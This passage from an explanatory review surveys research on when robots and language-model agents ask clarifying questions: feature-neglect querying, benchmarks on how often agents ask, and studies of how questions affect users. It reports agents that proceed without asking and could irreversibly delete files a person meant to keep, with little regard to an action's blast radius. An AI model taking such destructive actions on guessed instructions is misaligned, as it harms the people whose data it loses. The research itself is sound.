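Questions help only if the system asks when it should and the person gives a useful answer. Researchers have tested this with robots that learn from people and with language models given incomplete instructions.

### Neglected or unimportant?

Suppose someone guides a robot arm several times as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright each time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. The demonstrations alone fit both explanations, so this is another case of the ambiguity that affects inverse reinforcement learning.

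Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, present a method for such cases called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It gives each feature of the task its own β, the number that describes how reliably a person chooses well:

Pr(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a movement, φᵢ(τ) measures feature i, such as the distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. If βᵢ is close to 0, the person paid no attention to the feature while demonstrating, so the demonstrations carry no information about θᵢ. The method has four steps:

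1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, and the robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature, and picks the most probable set of neglected features.
3. It names those features ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests more demonstrations.
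4. It learns about the named features mainly from the new demonstrations, and about the others mainly from the original ones.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot requested more demonstrations without comment, performed the movement it had learned so far before requesting them, or named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The researchers scored the learned reward on a scale where 1 is the full range of the available movements. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it made no comment and by 0.016 when it performed its movement.

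Most of this difference depends on the fourth step. The researchers applied it only when the robot had named a feature, because otherwise the robot had no information about what the person was attending to. Without that step, the demonstrations from the naming condition lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the step in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. So the question may have helped mainly by identifying what each new demonstration was about.

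People overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature the question named, while those who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem. Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

The researchers told everyone that all the features mattered, so the study didn't test whether the robot can recognise when a person really doesn't care about a feature. They suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

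The method also looks only for features that vary. In the folder, every deleted file was an old PDF, so a system using this method would probably treat both age and file type as deliberate and not ask about either.

### Choosing between two movements

A person who neglected the laptop once may neglect it again, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot show two movements and ask which the person preferred.

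The usual method starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations, so it may use its first questions to correct wrong conclusions about features the person neglected. The new method discards those conclusions, keeps the ones about features the person demonstrated well, and assumes that irrelevant features have little weight. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain. The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it.

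In simulations, the new starting point scored 13.0% higher than the usual method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two neglected features.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with the usual or the new starting point, and with or without an explanation. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But people did not significantly prefer having explanations, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

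The simulations suggest this is a real difficulty. When the person had neglected only one feature, explanations raised the score at first, but the score fell as the questions continued. Answers about only the laptop don't show how to balance it against the other features.

In the earlier robot study, answering questions was less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would not have in practice. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, and participants worked from stated objectives instead of their own wishes. The study therefore shows that people can answer well-chosen questions, but it does not show that a robot can reliably choose which questions to ask.

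### How often do agents ask?

Language-model agents often guess when they could ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 descriptions of real software problems and gave the full versions to a simulated user. None of the six models questioned the user unless explicitly prompted to. Even when encouraged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, with accuracies of 84% and 89%.

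Later models vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model in which important information was missing and the agent had a tool for asking. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. An assistant that asked this late about the folder might already have deleted the files in question.

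The *harness*, the software that manages a model's context and tools, also affects how often agents ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with instructions that were complete, ambiguous or missing something. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth.

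Nobody answered these questions. The researchers instead estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions. The table covers the versions with missing information. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and respected all the constraints, including any the instructions left out.

| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
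|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. A missing goal stops the work, which gives an agent an obvious reason to ask, but an agent can finish a task that is missing a constraint without any sign of trouble. In the folder example, if the person means PO, the unstated constraint is to keep the recent PDFs, and an assistant that follows P can delete them without running into any problem.

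*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a 2026 paper that tested instructions for managing computer systems, also found signs that agents don't ask in proportion to the risk. Agents asked more often as the target of an action became less clear. But as the goal became vaguer, the rate at which Claude Haiku asked in the Claude Code harness rose from 30% to 34% to 63%, then fell to 50%. The share of runs in which agents went ahead hardly changed with the "blast radius", or how much an action could affect, although value-of-information reasoning implies that a larger possible loss should make an agent more willing to ask.

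### What do the answers add?

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client only before writing the software. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

| Information | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
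| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. With questions, GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, at 67%. Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. Of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, agents later got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model.

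Questions helped far less in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026). When simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased 74 web tasks in their own words, average completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441 out of 1. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent attempted what the user had mentioned but got something wrong. Only 17% lost points solely because the user had left out requirements, so there was less for questions to recover. Also, only 24% of the 609 questions agents asked were about an omitted requirement.

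The researchers then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion score on the rephrased tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that involved taking actions, with the original instructions, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. Requiring a system to ask can therefore take it further from the original task, though some real users might have wanted those constraints.

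Both experiments used language models to play the users, and in *SWE-Clar* another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. Real people may behave differently. *PersonaCUABench* cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which replaced simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were wordier, more polite and gave more complete information at the start. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" in its title. Real users may leave out more information that a question could uncover, but their answers may also be less complete.

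### Interviews and training

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with real people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a language model interviews someone about what they want. A person who says they like articles about tennis, for example, might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve.

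The researchers gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences. The topics were which articles to recommend, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants by asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

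The interviews often produced more accurate predictions than people's own descriptions or labels, and people said the interviews took less effort. GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating their value. Active task disambiguation later added that calculation.

Researchers have also trained agents to decide when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100%, so a better test also includes clear instructions. On a mix of the two, the agent correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. Training can evidently improve this decision, but the test doesn't measure how people respond to the questions.

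### People check less after answering

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that questions can make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and kept a list of fixed requirements on the screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements. For instance, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within one.

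| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. The recommendations did follow their stated preferences, which may explain why they accepted more of the correct ones. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with anything it had asked about.

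This weakens the protection a recycle bin provides. Suppose the person with the folder overlooked wrong deletions as often as these participants accepted faulty recommendations, with a loss of 10 for each overlooked file and 0.1 for each restored file. The average loss per wrong deletion would be about 4.0 without a question and 5.2 after one. A good question should prevent some wrong deletions, so asking could still be worthwhile. But the assistant shouldn't take the person's satisfaction as a sign that it deleted the right files.

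### Should a system ask by default?

Questions take time, and people often delegate a task so they can stop thinking about it. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation. That figure leaves out the time they spent answering, and they saved part of that time by checking less. The participants had also set time aside for the experiment, so the study doesn't show how disruptive a question is to someone in the middle of other work.

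A system can limit interruptions by asking early. By the end of the first quarter of the real client conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients had disclosed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request. A system can also state an assumption and proceed, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) treats as a separate category from asking and from failing to notice the ambiguity. For example, the assistant could delete the 7 agreed files and report that it had kept everything else.

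Another objection is that people answer carelessly or inconsistently. Many tests of agents can't measure this. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), for example, assumes that users answer every question correctly. The robot experiments with real people are more informative, since explaining what a question was about helped the robot learn a better reward from the answers. But the experiments didn't test whether someone would give the same answer twice.

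Asking again can make up for some mistakes. If the person with the folder gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, one "yes" about the Word document doesn't justify deleting the other old files. A second "yes", about a different old document, would justify it by raising the probability of O to 97%. The two questions are worth about 1.9. If the inconvenience to the person is 1 per question and the assistant asks the second only after a "yes" to the first, the expected inconvenience is about 1.4, so asking is worthwhile. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstood the first question could easily misunderstand the second in the same way.

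Some people may not have a settled rule for unusual cases. The participants Li and colleagues interviewed said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated, so they may have decided about some of these on the spot. That can be useful, since it is better to think about an old spreadsheet before the assistant deletes it. But the assistant should let the person say "I don't know", and keep the file if they do.

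Asking about a preference may also change it. In the first robot study, Merker and colleagues found that after the robot named one feature, people's demonstrations varied more on the others. This shows that a question can redirect people's attention, but not that it changes what they want. The interview experiment can't show whether questions change preferences either, because people judged the new cases after their interviews. If the questions had changed their preferences, GPT-4 would have received credit for predicting the changed ones. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare those judgments with those of similar people who had not answered any questions.
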